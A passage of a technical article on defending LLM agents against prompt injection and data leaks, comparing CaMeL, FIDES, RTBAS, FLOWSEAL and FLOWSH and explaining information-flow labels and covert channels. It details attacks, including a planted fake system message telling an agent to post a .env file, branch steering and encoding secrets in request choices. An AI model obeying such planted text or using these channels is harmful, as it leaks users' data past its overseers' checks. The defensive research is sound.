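| Dual model | The planning model handles untrusted text only by name | Plans based on the text's contents | The text and values behind the names |
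| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program before any of it runs | Situations the program did not foresee | The values the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The system removes the user's message before the model writes its reply | Replies that take account of the user's wording | Whatever the message has already influenced, such as a database query |

With plan-then-execute, as with the AgentDojo defence of choosing tools in advance, the approved tools may be enough to carry out an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that tidies a user's files and commits to using only commands that find and move files. A planted instruction could still get it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

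Map-reduce suits the recruitment firm whose candidate hid an instruction in a CV. A separate model reads each CV and fills in fixed fields, such as years of experience, and a final step ranks the candidates. The dishonest candidate can still exaggerate their own experience, as they could without hidden text, but they can't make the system mark down the others. The firm can no longer ask for a free-form comparison of the best candidates, though it can build a simpler one from a template and the extracted values.

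Context minimisation protects against a hostile user rather than a hostile document. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds instructions to offer a huge discount. The model first turns the message into a database query for current offers. The system then deletes the message, and the model writes the reply from the query results alone. The model can't grant the discount in its reply, but it also can't respond to anything else the customer mentioned.

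Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through ten applications but measure none of them. They recommend combining patterns and building agents for specific tasks, because they doubt that a general-purpose agent can offer reliable guarantees with current models.

### CaMeL's complete program

Google DeepMind's CaMeL is the best-known example of code-then-execute. Its planning model writes a whole program from the user's request before it has any information about the data, and an interpreter then runs the program. For a request to put Julia's meeting in the calendar, a program in this style might be:

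```
email = read_latest_email(sender="Julia")
if quarantined_model("Does this ask for a meeting?", email, answer="yes/no"):
    details = quarantined_model("Extract the meeting details", email)
    create_event(details)
```

The program can respond to the data, but only along branches that the planning model wrote in advance. In FIDES, the planning model instead chooses one action at a time with the tool results hidden, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026). Neither system works well when the untrusted data specifies what needs to be done.

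Writing every branch in advance gets much harder when an agent operates a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to this kind of work. CaMeL's programs for AgentDojo averaged about 5 tool calls and 4 branches, whereas the new programs averaged about 41 and 40. Roughly half of each new program was fallback steps that never ran. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks, even though its planning model never receives a picture of the screen.

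CaMeL also records where each value came from and can refuse a call whose arguments break a policy. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) measured the effect of those checks on AgentDojo's banking tasks, using GPT-5.2. Without the checks, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs and resisted all but one of 240 attacks. With them, it resisted every attack but completed only 18 of 48 runs.

In this test, separation alone gave nearly all the protection, and the additional checks had a major drawback. But AgentDojo's attackers mostly want an action that the user didn't ask for, such as a payment to a new account, which a fixed program rules out. The test is less informative about attackers who only want to change the details of an action already in the program.

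### What an attacker can still change

Foerster and colleagues describe the guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that the planning model alone determines which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover the values in those calls. If a user asks an agent to pay a bill, the program reads the bill, extracts the account number and makes the payment. An attacker who can alter the bill, or cause the quarantined model to return a different number, can redirect the payment to their own account through a call the user requested.

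The values an attacker can influence include text. Julia's email could cause the quarantined model to write a summary asking the manager to approve a transfer, and the manager would receive it from a trusted colleague's address. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues note that a draft may also contain sensitive information encoded in invisible characters, or a new injection aimed at the recipient's assistant. A person who checks each message before it goes out might well miss both.

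The quarantined model can leak private data if it receives any. In an example from *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, the plan is to read Alice's private notes and an attacker's email, have the quarantined model draft a reply based on both, and send it to the attacker. If instructions in the email hijack the model, it can copy the notes into the reply. All three parts of the lethal trifecta are present even though every call is in the plan. Giving the quarantined model only the email would prevent this leak, though the reply would be less informed.

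False values can also determine which branch of a program runs, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Programs for web tasks usually include a step that closes any cookie notice, so the researchers put a fake notice inside an advertisement. The quarantined model reported it as genuine, and the program clicked through to the attacker's site. A policy can't easily prevent this, because the screen position of a click doesn't show what is being clicked. The researchers tried two checks, comparing the screenshot with the page's code and asking a second model to confirm the first one's answer, and designed attacks that exploit the weaknesses of each.

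Some attacks try to influence the user's opinion. One AgentDojo attack tries to make the assistant say that a particular hotel is gorgeous and well worth a visit. Costa and colleagues don't try to stop this, because it doesn't change any tool calls or reveal private data. They suggest marking such text as untrusted when the user sees it, or blocking it. An email could likewise instruct the quarantined model to return an empty summary, and the user might never learn what else was in the mailbox.

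An attacker can also trick the user into sending out private data. Willison imagines a hijacked summary that contains the user's data in scrambled form, with an invitation to paste it into a website in exchange for a funny picture of a monkey. The agent makes no forbidden call, because the user sends the data. Text that the user pastes into the agent is also a risk, because the planning model reads the user's message in full, including any pasted script like the one in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

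## Information-flow control for agents

When the coding agent published a project containing an old API key, every step passed its permission check because no check had a record that the copied file came from a private source. Information-flow control keeps this record by labeling each piece of data and deriving a label for whatever the agent produces from it. It then checks the label against a rule at each sink, which is a tool call that sends data out or changes something in the world.

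### Labels and joins

A label has two parts. Integrity is how far the agent should trust the data, and confidentiality is who may see it. The simplest scheme has two levels of each, which makes four labels:

| Integrity | Confidentiality | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Public | The company's published price list |
| Untrusted | Public | A stranger's web page |
| Trusted | Private | The company's payroll file |
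| Untrusted | Private | A stranger's email to the user |

Data can always move to a place with stricter handling. A public price list may go into a private report, but the payroll file may not go onto a public page. In the same way, trusted data can serve wherever untrusted data would do, but not the reverse. The symbol ⊑ expresses both orders:

public ⊑ private  and  trusted ⊑ untrusted

If *a* ⊑ *b*, data labelled *a* may go anywhere that accepts data labelled *b*.

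The computer scientist Dorothy Denning generalized this idea in 1976 by arranging the labels in a lattice, an ordered set in which any two labels *a* and *b* have a join, written *a* ⊔ *b*. The join is the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both. If an agent combines the stranger's web page with the payroll file, the result is labeled untrusted because of the page and private because of the file.

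Two levels of confidentiality are too few for an office, where different people may read different things. Costa and colleagues therefore also use sets of readers as labels. Suppose Alice and Bob may read a budget, Bob and Carol may read a staff review, and an agent writes a memo that draws on both. The memo could reveal the review to Alice and the budget to Carol, so only Bob may read it:

{A, B} ⊔ {B, C} = {A, B} ∩ {B, C} = {B}

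The agent may email the memo to Bob, but not to Alice and Bob together. In general, data with readers *S* may go to a group of recipients *R* only if *R* ⊆ *S*. An integrity label can also be a set, listing everyone who could have written to the data. The join of two such labels is their union instead of their intersection.

A join never removes a restriction, and the result doesn't depend on the order in which the data arrived. One label can therefore cover an agent's whole context, however many documents it contains.

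### Biba's integrity rule

The confidentiality part of this scheme follows the Bell–LaPadula model, which keeps sensitive data from reaching destinations not authorised to receive it. In 1977 Kenneth Biba applied the same reasoning to integrity. Under his rule, as *SPA* states it, low-integrity data should not influence actions that require higher-integrity inputs. Once an agent has untrusted text in its context, it therefore may not authorise a sensitive action such as a payment.

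The rule works even if nobody recognises the attack, because it applies to every stranger's email, including the harmless ones. It would have stopped the planted message that made the email assistant forward the user's own mail. Permission checks allowed the forwarding call, but the assistant chose it after reading a stranger's message. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of ways to trace what agents do, likewise concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence and not only from content.

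### How FIDES tracks labels

Microsoft's FIDES uses labels to determine when to store untrusted text under variable names and which tool calls to allow afterwards.

1. **Labelling.** Each tool attaches labels to the data it returns. One label can cover a whole result, or each field can have its own. A mail tool might mark the sender's address as trusted, because mail servers can authenticate it, and the subject and body as untrusted.
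2. **Propagation.** The model's output gets the join of the labels on everything in its context, because there is no precise way to tell which parts the model used. A tool's result gets the join of the labels on the call, on its arguments and on any stored data the tool read.
3. **Hiding.** Before adding a result to the context, FIDES compares their labels. If the result would make the context's label stricter, FIDES replaces it with a variable name. It does this field by field, so the model may see who sent an email and when, but not what it says.
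4. **Checking.** Before a tool call runs, ordinary code compares its labels with the policy for that tool.

If the context contains messages labelled ℓ₁ to ℓₙ, its label is ℓ = ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ. FIDES hides a new result labelled *r* unless *r* ⊑ ℓ.

A tool call and its arguments have separate labels. When the planning model sends `summary_1` to the user's manager without reading it, the decision to send is trusted even though the summary is not. A policy can require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient while accepting untrusted text in the message body.

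Costa and colleagues build their policies from two conditions. The first is that the agent chose the call in a trusted context, and the second is that everyone who will receive the data already has permission to read it. For their experiments, they also made the second condition fail if the message contained an untrusted link, since a link can carry data out.

| Requirement | Tools it governed in the experiments |
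|---|---|
| Trusted context | Sending money, booking a hotel, deleting email, changing a password |
| Trusted context or permitted readers | Sending email, posting in a channel, creating a calendar event |
| Trusted context and permitted readers | Adding people to a calendar event |

The requirement in the middle row is a form of robust declassification, which lets private data reach a new reader only if nothing untrusted could have influenced the decision to send it. A user can then have the agent send a payslip to a landlord, but a planted email can't make the agent send it.

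Robust declassification does not protect against mistakes by the model or the user. The agent that published the API key had read nothing untrusted, so this policy would have allowed it to publish the key. Always requiring every recipient to be a permitted reader would have stopped it. Robust declassification would not have protected the employee who pasted in the phishing prompt either, because FIDES normally treats the user's messages as trusted.

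### FIDES on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues compared FIDES with an ordinary agent loop, the "basic planner", using an attack that names the tools the attacker wants the agent to call. With the policy checks off and GPT-4o as the model, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic planner and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. AgentDojo's scoring still recorded 20 successes against the basic planner and 3 against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and found no real injections. Some were calls that the policy had blocked, and others were actions it permits, such as creating a calendar event with no participants.

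The checks alone were therefore enough to stop the attacks. What hiding adds is the ability to get more work done while the checks are on:

| Planner | Policy checks | Tasks completed, GPT-4o | Tasks completed, o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Off | 84% | 84% |
| Basic | On | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES | Off | 61% | 78% |
| FIDES | On | 50% | 61% |

These are averages over AgentDojo's four environments, without an attack. According to the paper's summary, FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1, OpenAI's reasoning model at the time. Both figures are percentage-point differences, and the basic planner runs under the same checks. The summary also reports a loss of only 6.3% with checks off, but that figure is for o1. With GPT-4o the loss was 23.7 points.

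FIDES had a task completion rate 34 percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's with GPT-4o, and 23 points lower with o1. Part of the loss came from the models' difficulty with variables. GPT-4o often confused variable names, for example, so newer models may well lose less. FIDES also prevents some tasks by design, such as a banking task that tells the agent to follow the instructions in a file.

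Hiding data in variables can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In the travel environment with GPT-4o, the basic planner completed 73% of tasks under the checks, and FIDES completed 41%. Many travel tasks need only tools that may run in an untrusted context as long as nothing private leaks, so the variables made the work harder without making more tasks possible.

The perfect security score depends heavily on the labels. AgentDojo doesn't include any, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if any of the benchmark's attacks places text there. A company labelling its own data wouldn't know in advance where attacks will come from. The experiment is good evidence that the checks work when the labels are right, but it doesn't test how often people label data correctly.

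Correct labels don't guarantee sensible decisions, either. In one task, the agent must change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. FIDES hid the transactions' descriptions, which strangers can write, and left the amounts and dates visible. The model judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password without reading any description. The policy allowed this because everything the model had read was trusted.

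### A bug report with a hidden instruction

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) demonstrates FIDES with an agent that sorts the issues (bug reports) in a GitHub project. The agent can read issues, post public comments, and read and write the project's files.

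An attacker files an issue about a failed build. The issue ends with a fake system message telling the agent to read `.env`, a file where programmers often keep passwords and keys, and post its contents as a comment. In the demonstration, the developer has turned hiding off, so the model reads the whole issue and is assumed to follow the attacker's instructions.

| Call | Label of the result | Context afterwards | Outcome |
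|---|---|---|---|
| Read the issue | Untrusted, public | Untrusted, public | Runs |
| Read `.env` | Trusted, private | Untrusted, private | Runs |
| Post a comment | None | Unchanged | Blocked, because comments accept only public data |
| Write to a file | None | Unchanged | Blocked, because writing requires a trusted context |

According to the post's introduction, FIDES blocks the agent from posting a comment while any untrusted content is in the context. The configuration is less strict and limits comments by confidentiality alone, so the agent can read a stranger's issue and reply to it before opening a private file. That is probably the right setting for an agent whose job includes answering issues. However, an attacker who gains control of the model could still choose what it posts publicly, such as a link to a malicious download, as long as no private data is in the context.

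The rule for writing files also has a drawback. The agent has the file-writing tool so that it can correct obvious typos, but reading an issue that reports a typo makes the context untrusted, which blocks the correction. The demonstration therefore turns each blocked call into a request for a person's approval, which names the tool and the label that caused the block.

With the default settings, FIDES would also hide the issue's text from the planning model and have a quarantined model summarise it.

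### Label creep

Because a join never removes a restriction, a context's label can only get stricter. In Microsoft's example, one issue from a stranger makes the rest of the run untrusted, even if the agent moves on to an unrelated task. Researchers call this label creep. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes the end state, in which every piece of data carries every label, so the labels no longer distinguish anything.

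In AgentDojo, the policy checks halved the number of tasks the basic planner completed with GPT-4o, even without an attack. In the Slack environment, the share of tasks completed fell from 93% to 20%. A single unnecessary step can make a task fail. In one Slack task, GPT-4o asked for a list of all channels although the user had already named the channel, and this lowered the integrity of the context.

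FIDES mainly relies on hiding untrusted data from the model. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests graded labels that estimate how much of an input reached an output, so that a trace of untrusted data would count for less than a whole document. This would let agents do more tasks, but a short instruction can do as much harm as a long one.

Another approach lets the label get stricter in a separate agent. In *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026), a main agent passes untrusted material to a subagent, much as in the dual-model pattern, but the subagent keeps its tools. If the subagent reads a page from phony.com, its integrity label then includes that site, and it gets an error if it tries to write to a sink that accepts only the user's influence. It can still use tools whose policies accept the page's influence.

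### Permissive propagation and RTBAS

FIDES treats everything in the context as having influenced the model's output. Permissive propagation tries to identify which inputs did. A 2024 method by Shoaib Ahmed Siddiqui and others looks for a subset of the inputs that produces a similar answer, generates the answer again from that subset alone, and labels it based on the inputs in that subset. If an agent has ten documents and needs only two public ones to answer, the answer is labeled public.

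Testing subsets is expensive. According to Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RTBAS*, even the optimised version needs 16 to 64 extra model calls for a typical lattice with four to six levels. Their own system, RTBAS, estimates in one pass which parts of the history matter. It divides the conversation into labelled regions and then, before each step:

1. A screener picks the regions that the next step seems to need.
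2. The system joins the labels of those regions into one label, ℓ.
3. It blanks out every region whose label is not ⊑ ℓ.
4. The model chooses its next tool call from the text that remains.
5. Ordinary code compares ℓ with the limit for that tool, and asks the user if the call exceeds it.

Suppose a user has looked through recent payments on Venmo, a payment app, and the description of one of them contains a hidden instruction from Mallory to send her $100. The user then asks the agent to pay a friend a stated amount. If the screener picks only the user's request, the system blanks out Mallory's description and the payment to the friend goes through as a trusted action. If the screener wrongly picks the description too, the model may follow the instruction, but ℓ is now untrusted and the user has to confirm the payment. The screener's mistakes can waste the user's time or leave the model without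 information it needs, but ℓ still records that the model has read untrusted text whenever it has.

Zhong and colleagues built two screeners. One is a second language model that judges which regions are relevant. The other is a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affected the output.

On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, RTBAS prevented every attack that broke its policy. Under attack, it completed almost as many tasks as the undefended agent, losing less than 1% with the language-model screener and 3% with the attention-based one. These figures understate the loss from using RTBAS, because attacks also disrupt the undefended agent. Without attacks, the losses were 10% and 7.4%. The experiment skipped any call that needed the user's confirmation, so RTBAS would probably have completed more tasks with a user present.

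RTBAS also did much worse on Slack than on average, completing only 22% or 33% of tasks, depending on the screener. Many of those tasks require the agent to read a website and act on what it finds. No screener can help there, because the untrusted text is relevant to the task. Zhong and colleagues think the agent needs a person's confirmation for such tasks, as it would for a request to look up a lamington recipe and buy the ingredients.

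A separate test used 37 shopping, payment and flight-booking tasks to measure how well RTBAS handled private data. A system that asks the user about every tool call did so unnecessarily in 30% of cases. RTBAS asked unnecessarily in 8% of cases with the language-model screener and 16% with the attention-based one. With either screener, RTBAS withheld private data that the task needed in 11% of cases, when it should have asked the user.

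### Declassification and endorsement

Some tasks require exceptions to the labels. Declassification marks private data as releasable, and endorsement marks untrusted data as trusted. Both make a label less strict, which a join can never do, so any mistake in using them weakens the security of the whole system.

The safest exceptions limit how much information can pass. FIDES can include the format of a quarantined model's answer in the answer's label, ranking formats from yes or no at the lowest level, to a choice from a fixed list, to free text at the highest. A policy can then allow an untrusted yes or no where it would block untrusted free text.

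An exception can also depend on where the data came from. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests that signed documentation, or a code change from an authenticated maintainer, might justify a less restrictive label. A signature confirms the author but not the contents, so if a maintainer pasted in a stranger's text, the system would treat that text as trusted.

Costa and colleagues mention endorsing a document as trusted after a prompt-injection detector clears it, but warn that relying on such detectors can weaken the guarantee. If an attacker gets past the detector, the planted text is labelled trusted and every later check will accept it. A person's approval is also an exception, and its reliability depends on how carefully the person reads the request.

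### FLOWSEAL's model for releasing data

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) relies much more on declassification. Its system, FLOWSEAL, protects a personal agent from people who try to talk it into revealing someone's private records. FLOWSEAL leaves prompt injection to other defences.

In the main example, Jane's agent knows Mark's mental health diagnosis, and his former wife Emily wants to learn it. Emily shares a page that mixes true and invented statements about Mark's health, and asks the agent to tidy it by deleting the false ones. The agent writes nothing about Mark, but the statements it leaves in place are the true ones. Emily can also ask the agent to fill in its part of a shared document. In a third attack, she splits the request, asking for a one-word reply by email and for the details on a shared page.

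FLOWSEAL's lattice has three levels, with outside recipients at the bottom, the agent's working memory in the middle and protected records at the top. The user, or software that reads existing access lists, first registers each sensitive record with its owner and permitted recipients. Ordinary code then intercepts every tool call. When the agent reads something, the code adds any registered records it finds there to a list of those the agent has seen. When the agent tries to send or share something, the code allows it if the recipient is trusted and blocks it if the recipient is blacklisted.

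For anyone else, a separate language model classifies the proposed text as safe or unsafe. It receives only that text and the protected records the agent has seen, not the conversation in which Emily made her case. If the record's owner consents, the recipient becomes trusted for that record.

Shim and colleagues compared FLOWSEAL with defences that rely on instructions to the model, including SPR-D₂, an elaborate set of written steps for checking identity and consent.

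| Attack | Sensitive items leaked with SPR-D₂ | Sensitive items leaked with FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|
| Shared document to fill in | 52.2% | 0.5% |
| Deleting false statements | 75.6% | 2.3% |
| Request split across two channels | 43.8% | 2.2% |

Across all eight attacks, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the items. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the most useful instruction-based defence. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, the deletion attack caused no leakage under FLOWSEAL and 34.7% under another model-based check.

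Much of the system's performance depends on the separate model. When the researchers replaced it with a rule that always refused unknown recipients, the agent completed no tasks, because every recipient in that test was unknown and the records' owners ignored requests for consent. When they replaced it with a rule that always allowed the message, leakage in the shared-document attack rose from 0.5% to 24.9%. The paper's confidentiality proof holds only if the separate model never clears something it should have blocked. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrased secrets sometimes get past it.

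FLOWSEAL also often failed to deliver records when disclosure was appropriate. In a test where the owner would consent if asked, it delivered the requested records in only 32.7% of cases, compared with between 61% and 86% for the other defences, mainly because the agent asked for consent less often.

Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. They describe it as leaving enforcement to the language model, but the published algorithm checks the policy in ordinary code. With accurate labels, FIDES should refuse to edit Emily's page, because her request is untrusted and she is not permitted to read Mark's records. But it might also refuse many harmless replies to her, the problem that FLOWSEAL's separate model addresses.

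| | FIDES | RTBAS | FLOWSEAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main threat | Planted instructions | Planted instructions and accidental leaks | People who talk the agent into disclosing records |
| Remedy for label creep | Hides data behind variable names | Blanks out history the next step doesn't need | Has a model clear messages to unknown recipients |
| What a screener or checking model decides | Nothing | Which history is relevant | Whether the text may leave |
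| Result of a wrong decision by that model | Does not apply | Lost work or an extra question | A leak |

The success rates of the three systems are not directly comparable. FLOWSEAL's come from different benchmarks, and although FIDES and RTBAS both used AgentDojo, each team chose its own labels and list of sensitive tools. The last row seems a better basis for choosing between them. RTBAS can use an unreliable model because the model's errors fall on the safe side, whereas FLOWSEAL needs a model that is almost always right.

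### Labels for shell commands

A mail tool does one predictable thing, but a shell command can start other programs, which may read any file and contact any server. A simple system therefore has to label everything a command returns as untrusted and private. *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by monitoring what each command does. Several of the same researchers also worked on FIDES.

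The FLOWSH shell runs each command in a sandbox and records which files it opens and which servers it contacts. The command's label is the join of the labels on those files, those servers and the agent's context. FLOWSH holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command ends, then applies them if the policy allows it or a person approves. It can't take back a network request, so it checks each one before sending it. It also stores labels with the files, so a file made from private data is still labeled private when the agent opens it the next day.

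The researchers wrote 17 office tasks and ran each three times with GPT-6.2 Sol, a model from November 2026. They sorted the results by the labels of the data each task required:

| Data the task requires | Completed with a perfect approver | Completed with nobody to approve |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted and public | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Trusted and private | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| Untrusted and public | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
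| Untrusted and private | 21 of 27 | 6 of 27 |

The difficulty arises only in tasks that combine untrusted and private data, two parts of the lethal trifecta. FLOWSH let the agent work freely on other tasks, but with nobody to approve exceptions, the agent completed fewer than a quarter of the runs in the last row. The sample is small, but the pattern is expected, since the policy allows a network request if the context is trusted or the destination may read the data.

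To test security, Kim and colleagues assumed that the attacker takes full control of the model's output as soon as the planted text reaches the model. The results therefore don't depend on how well the model resists prompt injection. With nobody to approve exceptions, none of 40 attacks succeeded against FLOWSH, while all 51 attacks succeeded in a sandbox that allowed everything.

The researchers also counted how often a person would have to step in if each system asked for approval of every action it couldn't guarantee was safe. On the office tasks, FLOWSH needed 1.2 approvals per completed task, compared with 6.7 for the permissive sandbox. On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, the figures were 0.4 and 9.7. FLOWSH's task completion rate was 8 to 10 percentage points lower than the permissive sandbox's. The approver in these tests never made a mistake, and Kim and colleagues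 leave open whether real people would decide better with the information FLOWSH gives them.

Label creep still occurs on a smaller scale. FLOWSH counts a file as read even if a program only opens it. It also ignores the order of events within a command, so a file that the command writes before opening a private document is also labeled private.

### Missing and wrong labels

All of these systems depend on somebody labelling data correctly when it enters. In the May 2026 release of FIDES, data from a tool without labels counted as trusted and public, the least restrictive label. Microsoft listed this as a limitation and asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

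Microsoft's product documentation gives a stricter default that treats an unlabelled tool's output as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed. An individual piece of content without a label counts as trusted and public there too.

The stricter default fails closed only for integrity. If the developer of the GitHub agent had forgotten to label the file-reading tool, the contents of `.env` would enter the context as public, and the limit on comments would let the agent post them. According to another passage in the documentation, such a tool gets the combined label of its inputs, but those are also public here. A developer can set a stricter default for confidentiality, or turn enforcement off for a trial period and review the log of calls that FIDES would have blocked. The log would not include the leaking call, because that call breaks no rule.

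Labels can also be wrong. Zhong and colleagues found one AgentDojo case that RTBAS did not track because the planted instruction was in text labelled as the user's own. They also warn that two tools used together can remove the privacy label from data. If one tool is allowed to send private messages and another returns sent messages as public, the agent can send a secret to the user's own account and read it back without its label.

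Even careful labels involve guesswork. Costa and colleagues assume that an email's permitted readers are its sender and recipients, although one of them may have shared it more widely. FLOWSH gives each server a single label, so everything on GitHub is equally trusted, whoever wrote it. Its tests treated package registries as trusted, although anyone can upload code to the largest ones. If an agent that had read nothing untrusted installed a malicious package, the package would inherit the trusted label, and the policy would let it change protected files and send private data to any server.

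## Leaks that labels do not catch

Even if every label is correct, an agent can reveal private data without copying any of it. Suppose an assistant reads a user's medical letter and then opens a public web page about a particular illness. The request contains no text from the letter, but whoever runs the website may be able to guess the diagnosis.

### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes the general difficulty. A customer gives confidential data to a program somebody else wrote, such as a paid service, and wants to be certain that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner. The operating system can stop the program from writing to the owner's files or sending the owner messages. But the owner also has to receive a bill, and the program can encode data in it. Restricting the form of the bill can reduce this leak to a few bits or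 tens of bits. Lampson thought that eliminating it would take much more far-reaching measures.

Other routes are less obvious. If a system prevents one program from writing to a file while another is reading it, a program with read-only permission can signal by opening and closing the file. A program can also signal by alternating between heavy computing and heavy disk use, which a second program can detect from the effect on the computer's speed. This signal is slow and noisy, but a suitable code can get a message through if there is any effect at all.

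Lampson called a route like the last one a covert channel, one that nobody intended for communication. Any program that can read a secret and affect something observable has such a channel. Total isolation would close all these channels, but he judged it impractical and proposed masking instead. With masking, the customer determines everything an observer can see, even if the computer has to slow the program down or make pointless disk accesses. A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit the amount.

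### Explicit and implicit flows

In an explicit flow, the agent copies data into an output, for example by pasting a bank balance into an email. In an implicit flow, the agent's choice of action reveals something about the data. For example, an agent might email the word "hello" only when the balance is above 10,000. The email contains nothing private, but a recipient who knows this rule can tell whether the balance is above 10,000 by whether the email arrives.

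Emily's page about Mark's health leaked in this way, through the statements the agent left in place. A check that searches only the agent's own writing for private text would miss this leak, so the checking model that Shim and colleagues use also needs the protected records.

### How much a choice can convey

Like a fixed-format answer, a choice of action among *k* options conveys at most log₂ *k* bits. If an agent may contact any of 16 addresses, each request can convey 4 bits, and 64 requests can convey a 256-bit encryption key.

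| What an outsider observes | Possible signals | Bits each time | Times needed for a 256-bit key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent sends a message | 2 | 1 | 256 |
| Which of 16 addresses it contacts | 16 | 4 | 64 |
| Which of 256 addresses it contacts | 256 | 8 | 32 |
| The order in which it opens 8 pages | 40,320 | 15.3 | 17 |

The last row applies even if a rule makes the agent open all eight pages every time, unless the rule also fixes the order.

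Limiting the number and variety of requests limits how much can leak. Ten requests, each to one of 16 addresses, can convey 40 bits, which leaves 216 bits of the 256-bit key unknown, far too many to guess. But a four-digit PIN can leak in four such requests, and one diagnosis out of a thousand in three. The limit also has to last as long as the secret does. If it resets with each session, seven sessions are enough to leak the whole key.

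The number of requests an agent makes can also leak information. An agent that may make up to ten requests to two addresses can produce 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 different sequences, which can convey about 11 bits, compared with 10 bits if it always made exactly ten requests.

These limits can hinder a research agent, which may need more than ten pages or 16 websites. Masking avoids the limits by having the agent contact all 16 addresses every time, in a fixed order. The choice of address then conveys no information, but the agent makes 16 times as many requests.

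### What web agents reveal by browsing

*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (Liang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a website's owner can learn from the links an agent follows. When a page offered four distinct topics, the agent's choice correctly identified what it was working on in 93.8% of the trials that produced a signal. With 16 topics, accuracy fell to 50%, or 13% if the topics overlapped.

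If errors are spread evenly over the wrong topics, a choice among four topics conveys about 1.6 bits, while a choice among 16 distinct topics conveys only about 1.0 bit, well below the theoretical maximum of 4. When an agent isn't trying to signal, its choices are noisy, so offering it more options doesn't necessarily reveal more.

A series of increasingly specific choices works much better. With about six choices per question, the researchers' reconstructions of what users had asked scored 0.89 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing concepts. The score covers only the 94% of questions that produced a usable signal. The researchers had inserted links to their own site into saved copies of web pages, so the results show what a visit can reveal to such a site, but not how often agents would come across one.

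Four existing defences, including FIDES, lowered the scores by at most 0.03. This is unsurprising for FIDES, because the requests contained no private text. Costa and colleagues also treat the user's messages as public by default, so a question may have no private label for FIDES to check.

Liang and colleagues propose a defence that closely resembles Lampson's masking. It fetches every page linked from the current one, whatever the user asked, and the agent then chooses among the local copies. Requests for further pages still depend on the task, so the system mixes them with randomly chosen requests. With this defence, the score fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but agents fetched more than four times as many pages and the model's running time rose by about 30%.

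Other researchers have inferred private information from the sequence of sites an agent visits and from the size and timing of encrypted traffic. These are side channels, which Chong, a computer scientist at Harvard, defines as covert channels exploited by someone who only observes. Costa and colleagues leave timing and packet length out of their model, and Shim and colleagues exclude traffic analysis.

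### Explicit secrecy and noninterference

FIDES can guarantee a property called explicit secrecy. Let *d₁* and *d₂* be two states of the user's data that agree on everything public but may differ in their secrets, written *d₁ ≈ d₂*. Suppose the agent starts from *d₁* and makes some sequence of tool calls, and let *g* be the effect of that sequence on any state of the data. Explicit secrecy requires that

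*d₁ ≈ d₂* ⟹ *g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂)*

In other words, repeating the same calls on data with different secrets must give the same public results.

Noninterference is stronger because it lets the agent choose its calls afresh. If *A(d)* is the state of the data after a complete run from *d*, noninterference requires that

*d₁ ≈ d₂* ⟹ *A(d₁) ≈ A(d₂)*

The agent that emails "hello" when the balance is above 10,000 satisfies the first condition but not the second:

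| Private balance | Result of a fresh run | Result of repeating the first run's calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | Sends "hello" | Sends "hello" |
| 200 | Sends nothing | Sends "hello" |

Explicit secrecy compares the results in the last column, which are the same. Noninterference compares those in the middle column, which differ.

Costa and colleagues chose explicit secrecy, the weaker property, because they considered noninterference too restrictive. Under noninterference, an agent that had used a tool that might read private data could essentially no longer use any tool that might write public data. For example, an assistant that had opened the user's mailbox could not post a public comment about anything. They think explicit secrecy is enough to stop most practical prompt injection, and web browsers make a similar compromise.

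### The LLMbda calculus

Garby and colleagues proved a form of noninterference for agents that write and run their own code. Their LLMbda calculus, first published in February 2026, is a very small programming language. Its programs can send a prompt to a model, run code from the reply, clear the conversation, or make a temporary copy of it for a separate task. Every value has a label, and so does the conversation.

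The language also labels the program's current position. If the program takes a branch that depends on private data, everything it produces in that branch counts as private. An email tool that accepts only public data would therefore reject the "hello" message, even though the word is harmless.

CaMeL tracks branches too, but a subtler leak, which computer scientists have known about since the 1970s, involves a branch that the program doesn't take:

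```
a = true
b = true
if secret: a = false
if a: b = false
if b: send("hello")
```

If the secret is true, `a` becomes false and private. The program skips the next assignment, so `b` stays true and public, and the program sends the message. If the secret is false, `a` stays true and public, `b` becomes false, and the program does not send the message. The final test reads a value labelled public in both cases, yet whether the program sends the message reveals the secret. Garby and colleagues found a gap of this kind in CaMeL. In LLMbda, the only memory a program can change is the conversation, and the interpreter stops any program that tries to change a public conversation inside a private branch.

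A model's replies are partly random, so the main theorem compares probabilities. Suppose two inputs differ only in their secrets. If the agent always finishes, every public outcome must be equally likely for both. If it fails to finish with probability *p₁* on one input and *p₂* on the other, then

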